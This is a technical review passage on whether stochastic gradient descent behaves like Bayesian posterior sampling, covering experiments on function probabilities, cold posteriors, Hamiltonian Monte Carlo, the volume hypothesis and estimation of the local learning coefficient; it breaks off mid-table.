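### Does the agreement mean that SGD samples the posterior?

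In the main experiment, 913 functions appeared in both samples, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the product of the error rates for individual images predicts the probability of a whole function well. Ten difficult images can generate 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. The 913 shared functions may therefore mean only that networks in both samples misclassify the same ten or so images about equally often, which is a real similarity but one that a quite different learning method might share.

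The agreement doesn't have to come from gradient noise either. Mingard and colleagues cite a result for linear regression in which noiseless gradient descent produces exact posterior samples. The model has more weights than training examples, and its starting weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian prior. Gradient descent changes only the component of the weights that affects the training outputs, until that component fits the data, and the rest of the weight vector keeps its random starting value. The posterior for noiseless labels has the same form, because the data fix the first component and leave the prior on the rest unchanged. The function claim therefore holds exactly in this model. However, all solutions have the same LLC, as on the smooth zero sets discussed earlier, so SGD cannot favor solutions with lower LLC.

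For wide nonlinear networks, Mingard and colleagues tried a similar noiseless limit, the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinite width and infinitely small steps. Every function it produced also appeared under SGD and posterior sampling. Those functions accounted for only 65.8% of the probability under SGD and 77.5% under the posterior. Noiseless training therefore reproduces much of the agreement between SGD and the posterior, but finite steps, noise or finite width seem to contribute some of it.

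The paper addresses several limits of its method:

- *Infinite width.* The Gaussian process is only an approximation to the posterior of a finite network. As a check, Mingard and colleagues sampled ten billion random weight settings for a small network with seven binary inputs. SGD's probabilities were of the same order of magnitude as the exact ones, although with cross-entropy SGD found the likeliest function about twice as often as it should.
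- *Stopping at zero training error.* Training for 64 more passes reduced the scatter between the two probabilities with cross-entropy. It also lowered Adam's test error from 2.20% to about 1.7%.
- *Small test sets.* A second set of 100 digits gave similar results. Larger sets are impractical, since doubling the number of test examples roughly squares the number of runs required.
- *Easy, binary tasks.* This limit remains. Measuring a function's probability requires it to recur, so the method works best where the network makes few errors. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the optimiser may matter more on harder tasks.

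An earlier study, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found similar agreement for a network that learned Boolean functions, but also possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from the posterior.

These results support an approximate function claim for wide networks on easy classification tasks, but they provide little evidence about the LLC. An infinitely wide network has no finite set of weights at which to measure the LLC. Even in a finite network, the weights that give a particular set of labels normally fill a region of positive volume, and P_B measures the size of that region, not a scaling exponent. Under the 0–1 likelihood, a new training example either rules out a function or leaves its odds against other fitting functions unchanged, so the odds do not grow as a power of n as they do in the free energy formula.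 The comparisons are also too imprecise, since their scatter is about as large as the tenfold odds between the earlier quadratic and quartic minima.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of finite networks directly. They used a form of SGLD with momentum, a preconditioner and a step size that repeatedly shrinks and resets. They sampled a 20-layer image classifier (ResNet-20) for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and an LSTM with a convolutional layer for film reviews, then averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks for images and 7 for reviews. They measure temperature relative to the posterior, so the posterior has a temperature of 1 instead of the 1/n used in earlier sections.

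At a temperature of 1, the averages predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD, which reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Below 0.1, accuracy and log loss both improved a lot, and even at 0.0001 the average predicted better than the SGD network. For reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. Lowering the temperature to 0.0001 is equivalent to counting every training example 10,000 times and raising the prior to the 10,000th power.

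Wenzel and colleagues found that the posterior average had a higher log loss than a typical SGD run. If their sampling was accurate, this is evidence against the function claim for the networks they tested. Because −log p is convex, averaging the probabilities from several networks can never give a higher log loss than the average of their individual log losses. So if SGD runs were distributed like posterior samples, the posterior average would have a log loss no higher than that of a typical SGD run.

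They also looked for faults in the sampler, but its diagnostics showed that the simulation was accurate. On small networks with synthetic data drawn from the model itself, for which a temperature of 1 is optimal, the sampler agreed with a more exact method and cooling gave no benefit. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 in the CIFAR-10 experiment did not remove the effect. They also ran SGD to convergence, switched to the sampler for 500 passes through the data, and then returned to SGD, which recovered its original accuracy. The sampler had evidently not destroyed whatever advantage SGD gets from its starting weights.

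The prior seemed a more likely cause of the improvement from cooling. When Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for the image classifier from the standard Gaussian prior, each random network assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. But cooling the posterior still improved predictions when they changed the prior's variance. In fully connected networks, the improvement grew with depth and width.

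### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which avoids minibatch noise by computing each gradient on all the data. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over the loss surface. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum, follows its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. The accept-or-reject step removes the error caused by finite step sizes, so a long enough run samples the exact posterior.

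This takes an enormous amount of computation. For a ResNet-20 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, each sample required 70,248 gradient evaluations. Izmailov and colleagues drew 720 samples in three independent chains on 512 specialised processors, using as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training. They smoothed the activation functions, replaced batch normalisation (which makes the prediction for one image depend on others), and did not use data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

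They compared the average prediction of the HMC samples with several methods that need less compute. One was a deep ensemble, which averaged the predictions of 50 networks trained separately by SGD. Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images.

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
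|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGLD with momentum and a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

A single posterior sample would also differ from the posterior average, so comparing the single SGD network with that average is not a fair test of the function claim. The ensemble is a better test, and its predictions were about as close to HMC's as SGLD's were. This could mean that SGD is fairly Bayesian in its choice of functions, or that practical SGLD is not very Bayesian. The HMC chains agreed with each other more closely than either method agreed with HMC, so both still differ from it. Comparing averages is also a weaker test than Mingard and colleagues' counts, because different mixtures of functions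 can have the same average.

The differences were larger on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. The ensemble agreed with HMC on only 79.3% of these, while HMC chains agreed with each other on 86.0%. The ensemble was also more accurate than HMC, at 77.0% against 70.9%. Training data constrain a network less on unfamiliar inputs, so it is easier to see on such inputs which of the many functions that fit the data a method favors. Mingard and colleagues used test images from the same source as the training images, which could have hidden such differences.

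HMC samples cannot prove that the chains have covered the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, they found little sign that the chains differed, but some weights clearly had different distributions in different chains. The distribution over functions therefore seems to be more consistent across chains than the distribution over weights.

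*From Global to Local* points out that convergence guarantees for samplers without HMC's accept-or-reject step usually require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with the weights. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when there is more than one layer. The simplest discrete Langevin sampler can then diverge.

### Why cooling helps

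Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence for a cold posterior effect. At a temperature of 1, HMC was more accurate than both SGD and the ensemble. For film reviews, a temperature of 1 also gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried, from 0.03 to 10. When they turned off data augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the benefit of cooling disappeared.

This made data augmentation the leading suspect, but later work gives it only part of the blame:

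- *Data augmentation.* Altered copies provide extra information, yet the usual likelihood still counts each image once, so the posterior stays too broad. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that cooling the likelihood alone, and not the prior, is enough to correct this. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) finds that augmentation strengthens the effect if the altered images carry more information about the source of the data. However, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, constructed proper likelihoods for augmented data and still found that cooling helped.
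- *The likelihood.* Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common Bayesian models expect far more labelling errors than datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain. A cooler posterior trusts the labels more, which may be closer to what researchers really believe about them.
- *The prior.* Noci and Roth (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced the effect separately with a bad prior, with augmentation, and with artificial curation of the data. They conclude that it is unlikely to have a single cause or a simple fix.

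A review, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), still considered the effect not completely explained.

The dispute also affects which posterior SGD should be compared with. Without augmentation, the training loss and weight decay define a likelihood and a prior, so the comparison is clear. With augmentation, researchers disagree about the right likelihood, and the same SGD run can look Bayesian under one choice and too cold under another. SGD's temperature also falls as its learning rate decays, and in Wenzel and colleagues' image baseline the rate fell to 1/2,000 of its initial value.

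### Later comparisons

*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) also used the HMC samples as a reference. It combined ensembles with dropout and related methods, which randomly disable parts of a network. In several settings, including CIFAR, these ensembles approximated the posterior better than ordinary ones. Independent SGD runs evidently miss some of the posterior's variety, and extra randomness can restore part of it.

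Good predictions do not require that variety. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones generally did as well or better on data similar to the training data. A method's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how closely it matches the posterior.

More recent direct comparisons, such as Hennick and De Baerdemacker's two-moons experiment and Lavie and colleagues' study of attention, are smaller. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior. It argues that even SGLD would need unrealistically long runs to do so, and that SGD's distribution is also wrong on small scales, which the paper illustrates with a toy model. A small-scale error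 would refute the distribution claim but not necessarily the function claim.

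## Comparing gradient training with random sampling of weights

Random weights almost never fit 10,000 training examples, so Mingard and colleagues had to approximate the posterior. With a dozen or so examples, researchers can make an exact comparison using a method called guess and check. A computer draws weights from the prior, discards them if they misclassify any training example, and repeats until a network fits.

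In 2022, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used random sampling of weights to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that most of the weights that fit the training data, measured by volume, also generalise well. If so, any training method that samples without bias from the fitting weights will usually produce a network that generalises well. Good generalisation would then come mainly from the architecture, and much less from SGD.

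### Guess and check as a posterior sampler

Guess and check rejects all weights that do not fit the training set and keeps the rest in the same proportions as the prior, as Bayes' rule does with Mingard and colleagues' 0–1 likelihood. Each accepted network is therefore an exact, independent posterior sample, without SGLD's convergence problems. However, if random weights fit the training set with probability P, guess and check needs an average of 1/P draws per accepted network. If random networks labelled examples by coin flips, fitting 32 binary labels would take about four billion draws. Fitting 600 labels from ten classes by random guessing would take 10⁶⁰⁰ draws.

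*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why randomly sampled weights that fit the training data can generalise. Suppose random weights compute the correct function with probability p. A function that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so the expected prior mass of all such functions that fit the data is also at most 0.9ⁿ. The correct function always fits, so its mass stays at p. If p is one in ten billion, it exceeds the 0.9ⁿ bound after about 219 examples, and after 300 it is more than 5,000 times the bound. The argument works only if the architecture gives the correct function enough volume, meaning a large enough p. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions, not as an explanation in its own right.

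The volume hypothesis is about the architecture, the prior and the data, while the function claim is about SGD, and either can be true without the other. If typical weights that fit the training data generalise well but SGD finds weights that generalise even better, the volume hypothesis is true and the function claim is false. Comparing the average test accuracy of guessed and trained networks can refute the function claim but not prove it.

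### Training sets of up to 32 examples

Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by randomly sampling weights and networks trained with SGD had similar test accuracy when their normalised loss was the same. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to an unusual choice of starting weights.

SGD and guess and check each produced 2,000 small convolutional networks, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight started at a random value between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, which are smaller in larger layers, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check's accuracy hardly changed. Large starting weights give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first classifies every training example correctly,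 and SGD practically stops there. Guess and check is unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change the labels it predicts.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data. Test accuracy improved in almost every case. If the posterior were a stationary distribution of SGD, further training would not have changed the distribution of test accuracies.

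However, this posterior is not quite the right one to compare with SGD, because SGD minimised cross-entropy, whereas guess and check gives equal weight to every network that fits the training data. A network that barely classifies all 16 examples correctly gives each correct label a probability of about one half, so its cross-entropy likelihood is only about 1 in 65,536, while that of a network that classifies them confidently is close to 1. A posterior based on cross-entropy would therefore favour confident networks, as SGD does, and might be closer to SGD's results.

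Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 training examples for digits and 24 for CIFAR-10. Increasing width improved SGD's test accuracy but had little effect on that of guess and check, and it did not change the probability that random weights fit the data. Chiang and colleagues had found that guessed networks improve with width, but their result depended on comparing networks at equal normalised loss, and Peleg and Hein reversed it by normalising differently. Increasing depth made guessed networks less accurate and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

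### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that whether the volume hypothesis holds can depend on the network's shape. They studied recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The network represents the matrix as a product of d weight matrices of width k, possibly with an activation function between them. The training loss measures the error on the given sums, and the generalisation loss the error on independent combinations of entries that no measurement covers.

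If the activation function is linear or otherwise antisymmetric, guess and check generalises no better, in the limit of large width k, than a single random draw that ignores the data. As k grows, random weights produce a matrix whose entries are nearly independent Gaussians. The measured and unmeasured combinations of entries are then also nearly independent, so fitting the measured ones gives almost no information about the others. With a Gaussian prior, the difference between guess and check and a single random draw shrinks as 1/√k. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights finds a good solution in the two-layer linear case, so the function claim is provably false there.

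Increasing depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, so if the target also has rank one, most weights that fit the measurements recover it. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure falls as 1/d for linear networks whose prior includes a normalisation step. Simulations with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems.

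The result for large width seems to conflict with Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian processes, which generalised well at infinite width, but the two cases have different kinds of input. In matrix factorisation, each column corresponds to a separate input, and these inputs share no features, so their outputs in an infinitely wide network are uncorrelated. Similar images have correlated outputs, so the labels of some images provide information about others.

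Alexander and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem fixes the tolerance on training loss before the width goes to infinity. At any given width, a small enough tolerance might still make guess and check generalise. The LLC describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks to zero in a network of fixed size, so the theorem does not show whether low-LLC solutions generalise.

### Estimates of volume with more data

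Guess and check is too slow for larger training sets, so some researchers estimate volumes of weight space with methods from statistical physics. They call the logarithm of a volume its entropy. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) trained a small network to separate points on a spiral. Among weights with zero training error, those in the largest volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with network depth.

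In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to several larger tasks, using simulated molecular dynamics to explore the weights. The journal version (2026) reports that typical low-loss weights generally outperformed those found by SGD and similar methods, especially in narrow networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, the advantage disappeared in one example when the network was wide enough.

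These results support the volume hypothesis but count against the function claim. If typical low-loss networks outperform those that SGD finds, SGD is not sampling them in proportion to their volume. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers an explanation for tasks where networks memorise their training data long before they generalise. It proposes that gradient-based optimisers can "cool" the weights too quickly and trap them in minima that do not generalise, much as a rapidly cooled liquid becomes glass.

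Networks with the same test accuracy can also differ in their weights. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) taught networks modular arithmetic, some by entropy-based sampling and others by training with AdamW (a variant of Adam with weight decay). It then made both groups memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. Counting the functions the networks computed before memorising the noisy data would not have revealed this difference.

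### The gap between 30 and 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that Peleg and Hein's results differed from Yang and colleagues' because the two studies used different amounts of training data. To study the amounts in between, they used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training examples and Q test examples correctly.

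Counting these settings directly is impossible with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm. It takes a random walk through the weights, flipping between three and nine of them at a time. A move from the cell (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) succeeds with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

where g is the current estimate. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the estimate for the cell it occupies by a factor f greater than 1, which discourages it from returning. If the estimates were exact, the walk would visit all cells equally often. Once the visits are nearly even, the algorithm replaces f by its square root and continues with finer corrections. In this way it reaches networks that are far too rare for guess and check to find. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel and let them exchange positions. The longest run took 645 hours.

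They then compared the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors with the average accuracy after gradient training. Other accuracies were so rare, except those close to the most common one, that random sampling would almost always give an accuracy near it. The table gives the advantage of gradient training in percentage points, with full-batch gradient descent first and SGD second.

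| Dataset and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

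For the base network on MNIST, random sampling improved from 28.5% accuracy with 30 examples to 75.0% with 600, while full-batch gradient descent improved from 58.7% to 88.5%. The gap between the two methods was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in all twelve comparisons, although it grew between 300 and 600 in four of them. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes more important as the amount of data grows.

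This conclusion depends partly on measuring the gap in percentage points. On MNIST, random sampling with the base network made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch descent at 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many at 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap should also narrow somewhat whether or not training resembles posterior sampling, because two methods that both approach the correct function must eventually agree.

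In the same experiment, full-batch descent, which has no minibatch noise, was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. If minibatch noise caused gradient training's advantage over random sampling, removing it should have reduced that advantage. The advantage must come from something the two gradient methods share, such as the path from the starting weights or the tendency of gradient training to make correct answers more confident.

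Both methods used Adam and BinaryConnect, an algorithm that trains real-valued weights but uses only their signs in the network. They therefore differ considerably from plain gradient descent. Binary weights also have no continuous directions along which volume could scale, so the experiment tests the function claim but not whether training prefers low LLC.

### The volume around one trained network

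*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Scherlis and Belrose, measures the volume around individual trained networks. They define a network's local volume as the prior probability of a region around its weights where its outputs stay nearly the same. This usually means an average KL divergence of at most 0.01. The region includes a set of weights only if the outputs stay this close along the whole straight line from the trained weights to that set. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated this probability at about one in 10^360,000,000.

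The method estimates a region's volume by choosing random directions, finding the distance r to the region's edge in each, and averaging r^d, where d is the number of weights. Because d is so large, the few directions in which the edge is unusually far away account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost certainly misses them. Scherlis and Belrose used Adam's record of past gradients to sample flatter directions more often. This raised the estimates, but they are still best treated as lower bounds.

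One experiment tested whether volume is related to generalisation by training an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in two ways. One version received ordinary training, and the other had an additional objective that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images, so it generalised worse despite a low training loss. This "poisoned" network ended with a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, although its volume had been larger for much of training. The result fits the volume hypothesis, but it cannot show that ordinary training selects solutions by their volume, because the additional objective pushed the poisoned network to its solution.

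Scherlis and Belrose split the odds that training ends in region A instead of region B into two parts:

log P(A)/P(B) = log μ(A)/μ(B) + log ρ(A)/ρ(B)

Here μ is a region's volume under the starting distribution, and ρ is the average density of training runs in it, relative to that distribution. If training sampled the posterior and both regions had the same loss, the second term would be zero. They consider this unrealistic and endorse a weaker hypothesis, which requires only that the volume term be the larger of the two. Training could satisfy this hypothesis and still deviate enormously from the posterior. For example, if two regions differ in volume by a million orders of magnitude, training could change the odds between them by a thousand orders of magnitude. As future work, they propose a direct test that would measure the volume of starting weights from which training reaches each region.

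### Why large volume and low LLC can disagree

All these experiments measure volume at a fixed tolerance ε. At that tolerance, the constant c in the volume law V(ε) ≈ cε^λ can affect the volume as much as the exponent λ, which is the LLC. The effect of c can be very large when the weight space has many dimensions.

Suppose a model with 100 weights has two solutions of equal loss. Solution A is degenerate, with an LLC of 40, and solution B is regular, with an LLC of 50. Suppose also that the constant factor c in the volume is 10³⁰ times larger for B, which is roughly the effect of doubling a region's width in all 100 directions. The volumes around the two solutions are then equal at a tolerance of 0.001. At 0.01, B has ten billion times the volume of A, and at 0.0001, A has ten billion times the volume of B. A Bayesian learner would prefer B until it had about 45,000 examples. An experiment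 that compared volumes at a loose tolerance would correctly predict that preference but wrongly suggest that B has the lower LLC.

Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume scaled roughly as ε^(d/2), the law for a regular model. They suggest this is because they measured changes in the network's outputs instead of its loss, or because they used a Gaussian prior. Their sampling method alone could also produce this result. For the loss w₁² in a bounded two-dimensional region, the true volume scales as √ε. But the distance to the edge in a typical random direction is proportional to √ε, so a volume estimate based on the square of that distance scales as ε. The correct exponent comes only from directions almost exactly along the flat axis, which a random sample in millions of dimensions would miss. The measured scaling therefore does not show that these networks are regular.

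### Does a low RLCT explain generalisation?

Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, accepts that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling but doubts that the RLCT explains why networks generalise. Skalse (2023), in *My criticism of singular learning theory*, gives a counterexample, a model with 15 weights that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

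Skalse considers a model whose only training example is f(1) = 1. He argues that x⁴ has the lowest RLCT of the solutions because more weights can vary freely around it, although the constant function 1 seems the simplest. A Bayesian learner would therefore prefer the more complicated function. Singular learning theory applies to this model as well as to neural networks, so the theory alone cannot explain why networks prefer simple functions.

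The conclusion is right, but the LLCs are equal. Because θ₁ enters the prediction linearly, with squared error and this one example the loss curves in exactly one direction at every solution, so the LLC is 1/2 everywhere. If more data determined all five coefficients, each would contribute 1/2 whatever its value, and both functions would have an LLC of 5/2. Only the multiplicity would differ, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant.

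The posterior still favours x⁴, because a product of five random weights is much more often close to 0 than close to 1. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the weights that produce a polynomial with every coefficient within 0.1 of those of x⁴ have about 40 times the volume of the weights that come equally close to the constant function. Skalse's example shows that an architecture can give a complicated function more volume, but the extra volume does not come from a lower LLC.

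Liam Carroll, whose introductory posts Skalse had criticized, replied that the example was pathological. He expected the RLCT to correlate reasonably well in practice with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Skalse agreed on both points but maintained that this correlation requires assumptions about neural networks that the theory does not include.

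Daniel Murfet, a co-author of several of the papers discussed earlier, thought that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, although open questions remain, including the difference between SGD and the posterior. He thought it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse replied that this second gap was exactly his criticism. Murfet also objected to treating a low LLC as a large volume, since volume affects only the constant term of the free energy. He preferred to interpret the LLC as a number of extra bits, as Lau and colleagues do.

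### Effective exponents at finite scale

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob questions whether the large-data limit applies to real networks, even if learning is perfectly Bayesian. Vaintrob points out that a tiny change to the loss can remove exact degeneracy. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² has an LLC of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But with fewer than about 50 million examples, the posterior behaves roughly as if the LLC were 1/4. Vaintrob argues that the amount of data needed to reach the limit could grow exponentially with the number of parameters in the network.

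Vaintrob gives two cases where the singular approximation seems to fail. One comes from a theory of networks that learn modular addition, which experiments with Langevin sampling confirmed. In this theory, each neuron's weights are an almost independent sample from the same distribution. The leading term of the free energy comes from this distribution, not from the neighbourhood of any singularity. The term's coefficient is irrational, so it cannot be an RLCT, which is always rational.

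The other case is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. In trained networks, the singular values of such matrices often fall gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th largest, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. The singular approximation treats the small values as zero and assumes a clear gap between them and the rest, but there is no such gap. According to Vaintrob, it then gives the wrong power law for the free energy. The post leaves out much of the calculation behind this claim.

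Murfet addressed the general objection in the earlier discussion with Skalse, where he said that whether the large-data limit is valid is an empirical question. He pointed to Chen and colleagues' six-input network, in which the free energy formula worked with only a few hundred examples, but he considered it an open question whether the formula is useful for large language models.

LLC estimates are still useful under Vaintrob's criticism, but they measure how quickly volume changes at the scale of the sampling rather than a property of an exact singularity. For the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², an estimate at 10,000 examples would be close to 1/4, which describes the posterior at that sample size better than the exact value of 1/2.

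## The local learning coefficient measured during training

Researchers can track the LLC over a training run by saving copies of the network at intervals and estimating the LLC of each one. The resulting curves are the main evidence for the sequence claim, the claim that SGD passes through solutions in the same order as the posterior would as the amount of data grows. The strength of this evidence depends on what the estimator measures and on whether other accounts of training predict the same curves.

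### Estimating the LLC by local sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the trained weights w⁎ and measuring how much worse they fit. If the multiplicity is 1, the volume law implies that the volume of weights with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). A posterior with inverse temperature β weights this volume by exp(−nβε). The excess loss of a random sample then averages λ/(nβ), so multiplying that average by nβ gives the estimate:

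λ̂(w⁎) = nβ [E Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w⁎)]

For the losses w² and w⁴, the formula gives 1/2 and 1/4, whatever constants multiply them. The average E is over a local posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w⁎‖²)

in which the γ term holds the samples near w⁎. SGLD draws the samples by starting at w⁎ and repeating the update

w ← w − (s/2)[nβ ĝ(w) + γ(w − w⁎)] + √s ξ

where s is the step size, ĝ the minibatch gradient of Lₙ and ξ a standard Gaussian vector. The usual choice is β = 1/log n, because the average of nLₙ then matches the free energy to leading order. With 100,000 examples, this makes the sampler about 11.5 times hotter than the posterior. Even with perfect sampling, the randomness of the dataset leaves an error of order √(λ/log n), which shrinks very slowly.

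The estimator samples a local posterior by design, because it adds its own Gaussian noise and pull towards w⁎. The estimate depends on the loss around the weights, not on the method used to find them, so a sensible estimate is not evidence that SGD samples a posterior.

### How the settings affect the estimate

The pull γ makes the estimator undercount directions with shallow curvature. A direction with curvature h adds ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate, instead of the full ½. With γ = 1 and 100,000 examples, directions with curvature well below 0.0001 add almost nothing, as if they were flat.

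If the sampling chain is too short, the estimate can measure flatness instead of the LLC. In a direction with curvature h, the variance of the samples grows by about the step size s per step until it settles, which takes roughly 1/(snβh) steps. A direction that has not settled after t steps contributes about nβhst/2 to the estimate. If few directions have settled, the estimate is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of the curvatures, the Hessian trace, which is a measure of flatness. Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and chains of 3,000 steps for an image classifier with 50,000 training images. At those settings, directions with curvature below about 0.4 would not have settled.

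Steps that are too large make the sampler unstable and the estimate too high. Lau and colleagues recommend checking what share of the steps an exact sampler would have accepted, and aiming for 90% to 95%.

The LLC is defined only at a minimum, but a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. If there are points with lower loss nearby, the sampler drifts toward them and the estimate can become negative. Strengthening the pull toward the starting point prevents this, but the estimate then misses more of the directions in which the loss rises slowly.

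### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks provide the best test of the estimates because Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their RLCT. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. Their estimates closely followed the theoretical values across this range, both at randomly generated optimal weights and at minima found by SGD.

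Furman and Lau (2024) acknowledge in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that this comparison is imperfect, because a randomly chosen optimum could have an LLC above the RLCT. They also compared SGLD with a sampler that uses full gradients and rejects inaccurate steps, on a small ReLU network with between 100 and 100,000 examples. The two methods agreed almost exactly. Minibatching evidently did little harm there, but nobody knows the network's exact LLC, so the agreement doesn't show that either method was accurate.

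The 2025 benchmark *From Global to Local* computed exact LLCs at two kinds of optimal weights, the most degenerate ones and more typical ones. It compared five samplers' estimates with these exact values. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical weights but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. In networks with 10 million parameters, its average error at the most degenerate weights was near zero only at step sizes where many chains diverged. Two adaptive versions, which rescale each coordinate as RMSprop and Adam do, worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by LLC more reliably, but overestimated the LLC at typical weights.

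For one attention head of a small language model, RMSprop-style sampling gave consistent LLC curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without obvious warning when the step size was too large. Changes in an LLC curve are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute level, especially if the curve comes from an adaptive sampler. Researchers don't yet know why local sampling works as well as it does.

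### Polygons in a six-input network

The six-input network of Chen and colleagues is small enough for them to calculate some LLCs by hand and sample the whole posterior. It tries to reproduce its inputs from two hidden dimensions:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each example has one nonzero input, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The six columns of W are arrows in a plane, one per input. In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network does not represent the sixth input. The hexagon solution represents all six inputs, but its arrows are closer together and interfere more.

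The network has 18 parameters. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but the loss curves in the other 17 directions, so the hexagon's LLC is 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move a little without affecting the loss, which frees three more directions and lowers the LLC to 7. A variant called 5⁺ outputs a constant 1/12 for the ignored input, which improves the fit but fixes those three parameters again.

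| Solution | LLC | Loss | Penalty from the prior, ½‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
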